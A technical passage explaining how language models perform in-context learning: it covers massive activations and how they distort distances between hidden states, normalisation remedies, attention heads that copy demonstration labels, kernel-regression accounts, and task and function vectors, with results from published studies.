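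These values differ from coordinates that are large at most tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token. Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B also had them at other delimiters and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

In the film-review prompt, the first full stop comes after "I like this movie" when there are no demonstrations, and after "The plot dragged badly" when there are two. In LLaMA2-7B, the query's full stop should therefore have massive activations in the zero-shot run but not in the few-shot run, which would make the distance between its two states enormous for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Averaging over all the tokens of a review would include the same artefact. The final colon is safer in this model, but it needs checking in a model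 with massive activations at many delimiters.

Normalisation doesn't remove the problem. If a token has 4,096 coordinates, with one at 2,000 and the rest around 0.2, RMSNorm divides them all by about 31, which leaves one coordinate near 64 and the rest near 0.006. Any two tokens of this kind end up with almost the same vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes these near-constant vectors and finds that, in several Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add the large values and a few late blocks add matching values of opposite sign. A curve of raw distance against depth could therefore rise and fall sharply for reasons unrelated to the task.

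Later work has narrowed down the origin of massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction, which makes the affected states less diverse. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that one coordinate in the input to one MLP controls whether a token develops them. If so, a small change in context could push a token over the threshold and make its raw distance jump. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports the view that such outliers come more from the optimiser than from the architecture. Two models with the same architecture might therefore differ, so each is worth inspecting separately.

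Some models depend on the large values, so deleting them can harm performance. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged, which suggests that they work as constants and carry little information about the particular input. The dependence varies by model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that zeroing the values raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 5.1 to almost 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 6.1 to 6.2 in Phi-4. For a distance measure, one can leave the running model unchanged and correct for the large values in the recorded vectors.

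### Remedies and what they assume

Let $\mu$ be the mean of a reference set of hidden states, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of coordinate $i$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The main corrections are:

| Remedy | New vector or score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | $h - \mu$ | The shared mean is irrelevant to the comparison |
| Standardising | $(h_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ for each $i$ | Coordinates matter equally once they have the same spread |
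| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$ | All directions matter equally, and there is enough data to estimate $\Sigma$ |
| Projecting onto the label-difference direction | $\dfrac{(u_A - u_B) \cdot \hat h}{\lVert u_A - u_B \rVert}$ | The information of interest lies in the direction that the output step reads |

Centring fixes the cosine of (100, 1) and (100, −1), which becomes −1 once the mean (100, 0) is subtracted. It doesn't change the Euclidean distance between two states, because the mean cancels when one state is subtracted from the other. It also doesn't reduce the spread of a coordinate that varies a lot.

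Subtracting the zero-shot mean from the zero-shot states and the few-shot mean from the few-shot states removes any shift that the demonstrations give to all queries. Researchers who work on task vectors are studying that shift. They can keep it by subtracting a single mean from all states, computed over a reference set that balances both conditions.

Centring can also produce a margin that doesn't match the model's answer. If the average state in the two-dimensional example is (3, 5), its margin is −4. The zero-shot state (3, 4) has a margin of −2, so its centred margin is +2. The state is closer to A than the average state is, but the model still answers B. This comparison can be useful if the model has a general bias towards B, but it doesn't show which answer the model prefers.

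Standardising needs similar care when the answer is an unembedding vector. This vector does not come from the same distribution as the hidden states, so it makes no sense to subtract their mean from it and divide by their standard deviations. Preserving the differences between logits, apart from the constant that centring removes, requires dividing each coordinate of the state by $\sigma_i$ and multiplying the matching coordinate of the unembedding vector by $\sigma_i$. Centroids can go through the same transformation as the hidden states because they are averages of them.

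Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. Euclidean distance after whitening is called the Mahalanobis distance. Whitening needs much more data. For example, 500 states with 4,096 coordinates give a covariance matrix of rank at most 499, which has no inverse, so researchers have to reduce the number of dimensions first or add a small constant to the diagonal. Whitening also amplifies directions in which the states hardly vary, and these may be mostly noise.

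Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by checking how well cosines between words matched human ratings of their similarity. Standardising did best and improved the match in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary the most. Removing the mean and the seven directions with the largest variance generally worked, though not in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank helped everywhere, though often less than standardising, and it needs no reference set.

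These results make standardising a reasonable default for comparing hidden states with each other. But the evidence for in-context learning is indirect, because the test used human ratings of word similarity and small models from before 2021. A high-variance coordinate might hold the answer to a particular task, and standardising would then make the measure worse by reducing that coordinate's weight.

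Projection onto the label-difference direction is the safest choice for questions about the model's output. Applied to the normalised final state, it equals the logit margin divided by the norm of $u_A - u_B$, so large coordinates count only as much as they affect that margin. It misses differences along other directions, including most of the class separation that centroids capture at layer 34 of Llama 3 70B. Nearest-centroid classification is also a projection, onto the difference between the two centroids. Mean-based alignment measures how closely that direction matches the label-difference direction.

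### Position and the order of demonstrations

Even a well-chosen distance can reflect the query's position in the prompt instead of its meaning. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* placed film reviews after different numbers of demonstrations and compared the query states at layer 24 of Llama 3 70B by cosine similarity. States of the same review were more similar overall than states of different reviews, but in both cases similarity was higher when the two positions were close. Two unrelated reviews can therefore seem more alike just because they follow the same number of demonstrations.

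The paper's tentative explanation is that the model counts delimiters. In layer 2, most attention heads attended to line breaks and colons from tokens throughout the prompt. This would add information about the preceding delimiters to every token, making tokens with the same number of delimiters before them similar. The evidence comes mainly from attention plots for single prompts. But delimiters clearly matter to the task, since removing the line breaks, the colons and the words "sentence" and "sentiment" reduced accuracy on SST-2 from 91.6% to 51.0%, about chance.

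Reordering the same demonstrations also changes the query's representation. *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2025) combined one query with all 120 orders of five demonstrations and grouped the final-layer query states into 20 clusters by Euclidean distance. Prompts in the same cluster tended to share their first demonstration and, less strongly, their last one. The middle positions mattered less. The pattern held across several models and tasks, and two-dimensional plots for GPT-2 showed clusters from the early layers on.

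Pham and colleagues attribute the stronger effect of the first demonstration partly to the rule that tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. They prove that two prompts with the same first token converge to the same vector in an idealised transformer. The proof assumes simplified attention and unlimited depth, so it gives little indication of how large the effect should be in practice. They also trained small transformers with and without the rule, and the first tokens had an unusually large influence only when the rule was in place. The influence of the last tokens also depended on the type of positional encoding.

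The clusters could reflect real differences in what the model predicts. Pham and colleagues also tested choosing the prompt that gave the most confident prediction, with each prompt using four demonstrations from a pool of six. On Qwen-2.5-14B, choosing among six prompts, one for each possible first demonstration, gave an average accuracy of 89.6%, against 88.3% for choosing among all 360 ordered selections and 85.0% for a random choice. On Phi-2, the six prompts did slightly worse than the full search, at 64.6% against 66.6%. These results fit the idea that the first demonstration accounts for much of the variation, but they don't show that the distances between clusters correspond to differences in the answers. The clustering used raw Euclidean distances, so a few large coordinates may have contributed to it.

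The order of demonstrations can confound a study of in-context learning. If all the positive queries follow one order and all the negative queries follow another, their centroids will differ even if the model has learned nothing about sentiment. Varying the order independently of the query's label prevents this.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting a distance

1. Decide whether the question is about the model's answer or about how it groups queries. For the answer, use the logit margin. For grouping, use distances to centroids estimated from separate queries.
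2. Record the state at the same token in every prompt, and specify the layer and the normalisation. Keep prompt length similar with a control text, and vary the order of the demonstrations independently of the correct label.
3. Plot the norm of the states at each layer and list the largest coordinates. Calculate how much each contributes to the average cosine, and repeat the measurement without the top one to five.
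4. If a few coordinates dominate, standardise the states with a mean and standard deviations from held-out prompts. Draw these prompts equally from all conditions.
5. Measure closeness to the right answer relative to the wrong ones. For two labels this can be $\lVert h - r_{\text{wrong}} \rVert^2 - \lVert h - r_{\text{right}} \rVert^2$, in which the norm of the state cancels.
6. Report the raw and the corrected results next to the logit margin and the accuracy for the same queries, including the cases where the distance and the answer disagree.

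## How attention moves the query state towards a label

In the most common account of how demonstrations affect the query state, some attention heads compare the query with each demonstration and copy the labels of the most similar ones into the query state. If a new review resembles a positive demonstration more than a negative one, these heads mostly copy "positive", which raises the logit of that word.

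### One head's update

Let $h_q$ be the query state and $h_i$ the hidden state at an earlier token $i$. Leaving out normalisation, a head adds this to the query state:

$$\Delta h_q = \sum_i \alpha_i\, W_O W_V h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{(W_K h_i)\cdot(W_Q h_q)}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ project the two states into a small space of $d_h$ dimensions, often 128, and the score $s_i$ is the dot product of the projections divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) call this score a bilinear similarity in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* because it is linear in each state when the other is fixed. The softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $\alpha_i$.

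Suppose that a head attends only to the label tokens of three demonstrations, which are A, B and B. Copying from the A moves the query state by 1 towards A along the label-difference direction, and copying from a B moves it by 1 towards B. If the query resembles the first demonstration, the scores might be 2, 0 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.389$, the weights are 7.389/9.389 = 0.787 for the A and 1/9.389 = 0.107 for each B. The net shift is

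$$0.787 - 0.213 = 0.574$$

towards A, although two of the three labels are B.

If all three scores are equal, each weight is one third, and the query state moves by 1/3 − 2/3, or one third towards B. It moves towards B because there are more B demonstrations, not because the query resembles them more. This is majority-label bias, the tendency of models to predict the label that appears most often in the prompt. To cancel it here, the A demonstration's score must be ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the others. Against nine B demonstrations, it would have to be ln 9, or about 2.2, higher, so the lead of 2 would no longer be enough.

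Real heads also attend to tokens other than the labels. If the labels receive only a tenth of the attention and the other tokens add nothing along this direction, the shift shrinks from 0.574 to about 0.057. Several heads would then have to shift the query state in the same direction to change an answer.

### Encoding, merging and retrieval

The example assumes that the label of a positive demonstration matches a new positive review. For this to happen, the token "positive" must first pick up information about the review it labels, because it starts from the same embedding whatever comes before it.

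*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* describes the whole process as three steps:

1. Encode each input. The colon after each review collects information about the review.
2. Merge it with its label. Attention heads copy this information from the colon to the label token that follows.
3. Retrieve and copy. The final colon attends to label tokens whose merged vectors resemble the query state, and the heads copy the content of those tokens into it.

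The last two steps are again those of the previous-token head and the induction head, but here the match depends on the meaning of the reviews because all the colons are the same token.

To test the merging step, the researchers replaced the label words with letters such as "A" and "B", so that a label's meaning could not make it resemble the text. They then measured how much the nearest neighbours of the label's state overlapped with those of the colon's state one layer earlier. The overlap rose gradually and then jumped, after the colons had finished encoding their texts. The researchers also counted the heads in which a label token gave the preceding colon at least five times as much attention as an even spread would. The count was almost the same for wrong labels as for right ones. Tokens elsewhere in the prompt attended to their predecessors about as much, so this step is probably a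 general behaviour from pretraining that also serves in-context learning.

Wrong labels have some effect on the merged vector. A classifier trained on the colons detected the class of the text more easily at a correct label than at the colon itself, and less easily at a wrong label. The paper suggests that a few wrong labels do little harm because the label and the text partly cancel each other. It also suggests that wrong labels harm larger models more because their longer vectors leave more room to keep the label and the text separate. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

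For the retrieval step, the paper counts a head as an induction head if the demonstrations' labels together receive more than five times the attention they would get if the final colon spread its attention evenly. A correct induction head must pass a similar threshold for the correct labels alone. In Llama 3 70B, fewer than half of the induction heads were correct. Most heads that read the labels therefore copy them largely regardless of the query. In the example, their scores are close to equal, and they push the query state towards the majority label.

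The researchers conclude that the useful similarity exists only in the subspaces that the correct heads project onto. However, I expect that part of the shortfall has a simpler cause.

Each prompt had four demonstrations, and the datasets had up to six classes. If the demonstrations were drawn at random from equally common classes, about a quarter of the prompts would contain no correct label, and no head could count as correct on those. The paper also compares the average head with the best head, which it picks separately for each prompt. With 64 heads per layer, the best one would score well even if they all attended at random. The overlap between datasets is more convincing, since many of the same heads were correct on several tasks.

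The account also explains why each extra demonstration helps less than the one before. If all demonstrations have equal scores, the second receives half of the attention weight, while the 16th receives only 1/16. In plots of one good head on a few SST-2 prompts, the division of attention changed a lot between one and two demonstrations and hardly at all between 15 and 16.

### A similarity in about ten dimensions

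Stronger evidence for a special subspace comes from a model that classifies images. De Senneville and colleagues tested Ministral 3 (3B), which takes images and text. Each prompt contained three labelled examples of each of three classes and one query image. The labels were made-up words such as "Rud", so the model could not name the class from memory. It answered 82.4% of the queries correctly.

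The state at each colon had 3,072 coordinates. When the researchers compared the query's colon with the average colon of each class by dot product, they classified the images barely better than chance. They then trained a projection to 128 dimensions in which images of the same class had large dot products. At the best layer, the projected states gave about 90% accuracy, and roughly ten dimensions accounted for most of it. Removing the top 15 directions from the hidden states at that layer lowered the model's own accuracy by 12.9 points. Removing a random 128-dimensional subspace lowered it by 1.9 points, and doubling the states' components along the 15 directions raised it by 3.9.

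The poor result in the full space does not necessarily contradict the 84% that centroids reached in Llama 3 70B, because that test used Euclidean distance and 256 labelled examples, while this one used raw dot products and three examples per class. A large component shared by all states could easily hide the differences between classes in these dot products. Whether a similarity "exists only in a subspace" therefore depends partly on the distance measure used.

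In a test with two examples per class, removing the learned subspace lowered accuracy on an image classification benchmark by 11 points but raised it by 6.5 points on a task where the model had to decide whether two images match. The answer to the matching task depends on comparing the two images in the query, so a resemblance to earlier examples would only mislead the model. The projection helped sort SST-2 film reviews by sentiment, although the researchers had trained it only on images.

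### Cutting the links one at a time

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* tests the three steps by removing attention links between particular tokens. Llama 3 8B with four demonstrations had an average accuracy of 68.55% on six datasets, where guessing would give 32.50%. These are the changes when the researchers removed links in all layers, in percentage points:

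| Links removed | Change in accuracy | Change with as many random links removed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration texts to their colons | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text to the final colon | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Demonstration colons to their labels | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Demonstration labels to the final colon | −10.22 | −0.06 |
| None, but the prompt has no demonstrations | −17.90 | |

The random controls show that it matters which links are cut, not just how many. Cutting the labels off from the final colon lowered the score by 10.22 points, so the model uses direct copying. The loss was nearly as large (10.03 points) when they were cut off only in the lower half of the layers, which is earlier than one might expect for the last of three steps.

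The large loss in the first row leaves the model at 37.95%, well below the 50.65% it reaches with no demonstrations. Damaged demonstrations are evidently worse than none, perhaps because the model still copies their labels without the information about which label belongs to which kind of text. The 30-point loss therefore doesn't measure how much encoding the demonstrations helps.

Demonstrations must help the model in ways other than direct copying, because cutting the labels off lowers performance by 7.68 points less than removing the demonstrations does.

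### Routes around the direct link

One such route uses the encoding of the query. More demonstrations improve the encoding at the colon, and the residual stream carries it directly to the output step. The model can then decode an answer from it without copying a label. This route can also bias predictions. On SST-2, the researchers replaced the final colon with other tokens, some of which already favoured "positive" or "negative" when decoded at layer 0. The model's final predictions tended to favour the same label.

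Label information can also pass from one colon to another. The colon in the fourth demonstration is in the same position as the colon of a query that follows three demonstrations, so its state may already contain a retrieved label. The final colon can copy that label without attending to any label token. Removing all links between colons lowered accuracy by 1.56 points, so this route seems minor.

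The experiment also left indirect paths open. A line break after a label, or a word of the query, can attend to the label, and the final colon can then attend to that token. The paper doesn't measure how much information moves this way, but the large effect of template words and punctuation in the experiments of Bai and colleagues makes these paths plausible.

The paper also lists parallel circuits, which are several copies of the three steps running at different depths. These explain why the steps overlap across layers, but they can't account for the remaining 7.68 points, because the cut removed the direct link in every layer.

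The routes interact, and demonstrations that have lost one of them can reduce performance through another. The ratio of 10.22 to 17.90 is therefore not the share of in-context learning that copying explains. In Falcon 7B, cutting off the labels lowered performance by 5.92 points and removing the demonstrations lowered it by only 4.28, so the same calculation would give a share larger than one.

### Query and key matrices as a learned metric

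An earlier study, *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024), proposed that in the heads that do the copying, the query and key matrices act as two "towers" that learn a similarity metric between the query and the demonstrations, while the value and output matrices extract the label.

They started with a toy prompt for GPT2-large, in which "love" and "like" had the label "bar", "eight" and "two" had the label "foo", and the query was "one". In one head, they decoded the vectors at each label token into words. The vector the head would copy from a "bar" decoded to words such as "BAR" and "Barron". The key at the first "bar" decoded to "kisses", "love" and "happiness", and the key at the last "foo" to "three", "two" and "twelve". So the key represented the demonstration and the copied vector represented its label, as the account requires.

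In Llama-7B and GPT-J, the researchers then identified six heads that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar", about 1% of all heads, and set their parameters to zero. Average accuracy on five datasets fell from 87.6% to 24.4%, but this average covers cases in which they removed only the six heads for the correct label. In Llama-7B, removing the "foo" heads lowered accuracy from 86.0% to nearly zero when "foo" was correct, and raised it from 89.0% to 99.2% when "bar" was correct. With two labels, an accuracy far below 50% means that the model is giving the other label. The result is therefore clear evidence that these heads write label words, but weaker evidence that they choose the right one.

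The evidence for the choice is that attention follows the correct label. When the researchers swapped the labels so that "bar" became correct, the "foo" heads in Llama-7B attended 21.8% less to the "foo" tokens, and the "bar" heads attended 91.4% more to the "bar" tokens. However, the demonstrations with the correct label were always the last two before the query, so a head that attends more to recent labels would show the same pattern. Yu and Ananiadou found that reversing the order of the demonstrations, without changing their labels, also shifted attention in this way.

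They attribute this recency bias to a positional term in the attention scores. Removing the term from the 12 heads reduced the variation in accuracy between orders by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J, so most of the variation must have another source, probably the earlier layers. They also tested majority-label bias by deleting one of two "foo" demonstrations, which left half as many "foo" as "bar" demonstrations. Total attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose, as expected from the softmax. Strengthening the contribution of the rarer label reduced the effect of such imbalances on accuracy by 29.1% in Llama-7B and 14.9% in GPT-J.

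"Metric" is a loose term here, because a metric must be symmetric and swapping the two states in $(W_K h_i)\cdot(W_Q h_q)$ generally changes the score. The later image experiments support the broader idea of a learned similarity, and avoid the problem with recency by projecting onto one fixed subspace for many randomly sampled tasks.

### Kernel regression and the order of demonstrations

The weighted vote in the example also has an older name in statistics. Kernel regression predicts an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on similar cases:

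$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)} .$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the text and label of demonstration $i$, and $K$ measures similarity. With $K = e^{s_i}$, the example gives A a share of 0.787 and B 0.213, which are the same as the attention weights. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes ordinary attention as kernel regression with this exponential kernel.

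Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, argued that language models do something similar with whole demonstrations. They assumed that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each task, and proved that the ideal Bayesian prediction approaches a kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows. Some error remains no matter how many demonstrations there are, and it is larger when the task differs more from the pretraining text. The kernel in the proof is an inner product without the exponential used in attention, and they call its correspondence to attention a loose analogy.

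Their experiments are closer to actual models. For each of GPT-J's 448 heads, they took the largest attention weight within each demonstration and averaged the labels using these weights. On SST-2, the best head reproduced 89.2% of the model's predictions, which is impressive for a single head, although choosing the best of 448 favours a high result. A single head chosen for all six of their tasks reproduced between 62% and 82%. Attention was also higher for demonstrations that led the model to similar predictions when it processed them alone, but the correlation was modest.

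The main objection is that this kernel regression must give the same answer for every order of the demonstrations, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, whereas a language model's answer can change with the order. Han and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* later cited it as a reason to reject the account. That paper attributes the order effect to colons at nearby positions having similar states, which makes the final colon match recent labels more strongly.

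The objection rules out a kernel that compares only the texts, but not weighted averages in general, because the weights can also depend on position. Suppose the last B in the example gets an extra 2 added to its score for being recent. The scores become 2, 0 and 2, the weights become 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468, and the query state moves by 0.063 towards B instead of 0.574 towards A. The positional term that Yu and Ananiadou found in attention scores would work like this. But a kernel with a free positional term can fit almost any order effect, so it explains the effect only once someone has measured the term independently.

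Han and colleagues also concede a second difficulty, which is that models often keep much of their accuracy when the labels are random. Random labels carry no information, so neither does their weighted average. The route through the query's own encoding could explain the remaining accuracy, since a model that already recognises praise doesn't need to learn it from the labels.

### When the correct label is missing

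Under both the copying account and kernel regression, a model can only produce labels that appear in the prompt, so prompts without the correct label are a good test of both. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Llama 3 8B scored 33.43% on such prompts, about the same as guessing and much worse than the 50.65% it scored without demonstrations. Cutting the labels off from the final colon raised its accuracy by 22.95 points, to 56.38%, and raised Falcon 7B's by 29.26 points.

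This is good evidence that copying happens, because the only answers to copy here are wrong, and removing the copying helps. The main experiment probably also included some prompts without the correct label, where the cut would have helped, so the loss on the other prompts was probably larger than the overall loss of 10.22 points.

But the model still gets many of these answers right, and demonstrations can help. In one example from the paper, three demonstrations matched people with professions, and the query was "Michael Jordan". None of the demonstrations had the label "Athlete", and in the layer with the most induction, the final colon hardly attended to the labels. The probability of "Athlete" still rose from 0.89 without demonstrations to 1.00 with them. This is only one example, and the probability was already high, but copying can't explain the increase.

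Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, propose that demonstrations also remove information from the query state. Without demonstrations, the state for a person's name contains information for many tasks, such as the person's profession or gender. The researchers looked for "denoising heads", attention heads whose removal lowers the share of variation in the query states that lies in a task-relevant subspace. These heads attend mostly to the query's own tokens and are rarely the heads that read the demonstrations' labels.

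With eight demonstrations, none of which had the correct label, Llama 3 8B answered 21.66% of queries correctly. Switching off the denoising heads lowered this to 7.52%, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 18.94%. When the correct label was present, switching off the denoising heads only lowered accuracy from 80.47% to 75.11%, presumably because copying still worked. These accuracies count an answer as correct only if it scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so they are not comparable with the 33.43% above, which considers only the labels. Two other Llama models depended on their denoising heads about as much or more, and accuracy in the smallest, Llama 3.2-1B, fell from 14.54% to 1.06%. Two Qwen 2.5 models depended on them less. Accuracy in the instruction-tuned one, which has three billion parameters, fell from 48.70% to 37.51%.

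Removing part of the query state can bring the state closer to an answer vector without adding anything in that vector's direction. For example, the state (1, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with an answer vector along the first axis. If a head halves the second coordinate, the similarity rises to 0.55, although the first coordinate hasn't changed. A smaller angle therefore doesn't prove that the model has copied a label.

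Cho and colleagues could not improve on the zero-shot result for naming capitals by filtering information out of the query state. Copying from the demonstrations doesn't help either, since they don't include the capital of a new country. The model has to infer from the prompt that it should name a capital and then recall the right one.

Some heads may specialise in conveying the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with the heads that contribute to function vectors. In all three of its models, removing the function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance on 19 tasks more than removing the induction heads did. Removing the induction heads had the larger effect on how much prediction improved over the course of a text, reducing that improvement more.

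Small models can also develop either kind of mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. Models trained on many chains formed induction heads and looked up what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. Those trained on few chains identified which chain had produced the sequence and used transition probabilities stored in their weights.

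## Task vectors as a displacement shared by all queries

If attention heads copy the labels of similar demonstrations, each query moves differently, because each resembles different demonstrations. In a rival account, the model condenses the demonstrations into a single vector that works for any query. To name the capital of Egypt, the model would need only a vector that represents the task of naming capitals, not a demonstration about a similar country.

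Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, express this as an equation. If $T$ is the model, $S$ the demonstrations and $x$ the query, then

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S)),$$

where $\theta$ does not depend on the query and $f$ has no direct access to the demonstrations. They call $\theta$ a task vector. (The same name also exists for a direction in a model's weights, which is a different thing.) Nothing in a transformer guarantees this separation, since the last token can attend to both the demonstrations and the query at every layer.

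### Extracting a vector and inserting it

Hendel and colleagues enforced the separation in three steps:

1. Put the demonstrations before a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and record the last arrow's hidden state after some layer $L$. This state is the task vector.
2. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replace the arrow's state after layer $L$ with the task vector.
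3. Let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The experiments covered seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or giving the next letter. With the best choice of $L$, a middle layer, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with real demonstrations. Without the vector, they reached only 10–20%.

The vector also usually overrode conflicting demonstrations. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense and the vector came from a gerund task, the model answered with the correct gerund 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its answer matched the vector 77% and 78% of the time. However, inserting the vector erases all the information in the arrow's representation at layer $L$, so the test mainly shows that the demonstrations have little direct influence after that layer.

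Replacing the state gives all queries exactly the same state at layer $L$, so the distance to any given answer vector, such as "Paris" or "Cairo", is the same for every query, and no classifier could tell the queries apart from this state. The model still answers most of them correctly, because later layers can get the query's content from its own tokens. A query state can therefore contain what the demonstrations contribute but no information about which answer is right.

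Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added a vector to the state instead of replacing it, which makes it a true displacement. They first averaged the last token's state over many antonym prompts and added the average to zero-shot prompts. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this gave 24.3% accuracy. They got better results by combining the outputs of a few attention heads:

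1. For each head, average its output at the last token over prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Shuffle the labels in some prompts so that they no longer demonstrate it. Run the model on these, replacing one head's output with its average.
3. Score the head by how much this raises the probability of the correct answer, averaged over tasks and prompts.
4. Take the heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs for the task.

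They called the sum a function vector. With $\bar a_j^{\,t}$ for the average output of head $j$ on task $t$ and $\mathcal{A}$ for the chosen heads, it is

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_j^{\,t} .$$

For GPT-J, $\mathcal{A}$ had only 10 of the 448 heads. Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through each model, with the following average accuracies on six tasks:

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
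|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zero-shot | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so GPT-J's 57.5% would probably be lower if all queries were counted. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector added, compared with 1.5% without it.

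Researchers have since proposed many other ways to extract such vectors. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that these methods vary widely in where and how they take the vector, and calls for a direct criterion of quality. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a behavioural criterion: inserting the vector must work nearly as well as the demonstrations and better than a zero-shot prompt. Not every task meets this criterion. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on string lengths, the state of the last token was not enough to convey the rule.

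### What a shared shift can do at the output step

Suppose first that the shift $v$ comes after the last layer, so that only the output step follows. Before normalisation, the margin between labels A and B becomes

$$(u_A - u_B)\cdot(h + v) = (u_A - u_B)\cdot h + (u_A - u_B)\cdot v .$$

The last term is the same for every query. Normalisation then rescales the margin without changing its sign, so it doesn't affect which label is chosen.

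If two queries have A-minus-B margins of −1 and −3, the model answers B to both. Suppose the correct answers are A for the first and B for the second. A shared shift of 2 changes the margins to 1 and −1, so the model gets both right. If the original margins are swapped, the first query needs a shift of more than 3 to get A and the second needs a shift of less than 1 to stay at B, so no shared shift gets both right.

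A shared shift can correct a bias towards one label, but it works for two labels only if every A query already has a higher margin than every B query. It also leaves the differences between query states unchanged, since $(h_1 + v) - (h_2 + v) = h_1 - h_2$. The centroids of the two classes both move by $v$, and separability at that layer stays the same.

The shift adds an amount to each token's logit before normalisation, and that amount is the same for every query. It could raise "positive" and "negative" above "great" and "5/5" for every film review. It could also raise the names of capitals above all other words, but the state for Egypt would already have to favour "Cairo" over "Paris".

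Antonyms are harder to explain with a shared displacement. Suppose a model without demonstrations tends to repeat its input, so that the margin of "small" over "big" is −2 for the query "big" and +2 for the query "small". The right answers need the opposite signs, and adding the same constant to both margins can't reverse both. Todd and colleagues give a similar argument for word embeddings. If adding $v$ turned every word into its antonym, adding it twice would return the original word, so $2v$ would have to be zero. But their function vector produced the right antonym in 48.2% of zero-shot prompts, so the layers after the insertion must treat the queries differently.

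### How later layers can apply the same vector differently

A small MLP is enough to solve the case in which the margins were in the wrong order. Let $q$ be a feature of the query that equals 1 for the A query and −1 for the B query, and let $t$ be 1 if someone has added the task vector and 0 otherwise. One unit of the MLP computes $\max(0,\, q + t - 1)$, and the layer adds four times the result to the margin:

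| Query | Original margin | Unit without the vector | Unit with the vector | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should get A | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Should get B | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The added vector is the same in both rows, but it changes only the first query's margin. The unit responds only when both the right query feature and the task vector are present.

Attention can have a similar effect. Ignoring normalisation, adding $v$ to the query state changes a head's score for token $i$ by $(W_K h_i)\cdot(W_Q v)/\sqrt{d_h}$. A vector for the capitals task could therefore make a head attend to the country's name, which differs from query to query. Something like this must happen in Hendel and colleagues' experiments, because the inserted state contains no information about the real query.

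Todd and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that function vectors work through later computation. The first is that the vectors are effective when added in early and middle layers but have almost no effect in late ones. If they acted directly on the output, they would work equally well from any layer, because the residual stream would carry them there. Part of the drop might have a simpler cause. The norm of the hidden state often grows with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length changes the state's direction less in late layers.

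The second kind of evidence comes from decoding the vectors with the output step. The vector for capitals decoded to words such as "Paris" and "London", so it might work just by making such words more likely. To test this, the researchers constructed other vectors that decoded to almost the same distribution over words. Accuracy on capitals fell from 83.2% with the original vector to 29.0% with the constructed one, while accuracy on antonyms fell only from 48.2% to 39.6%. Making the output words more likely therefore explains much of the effect on some tasks, such as antonyms, and rather little on others, such as capitals.

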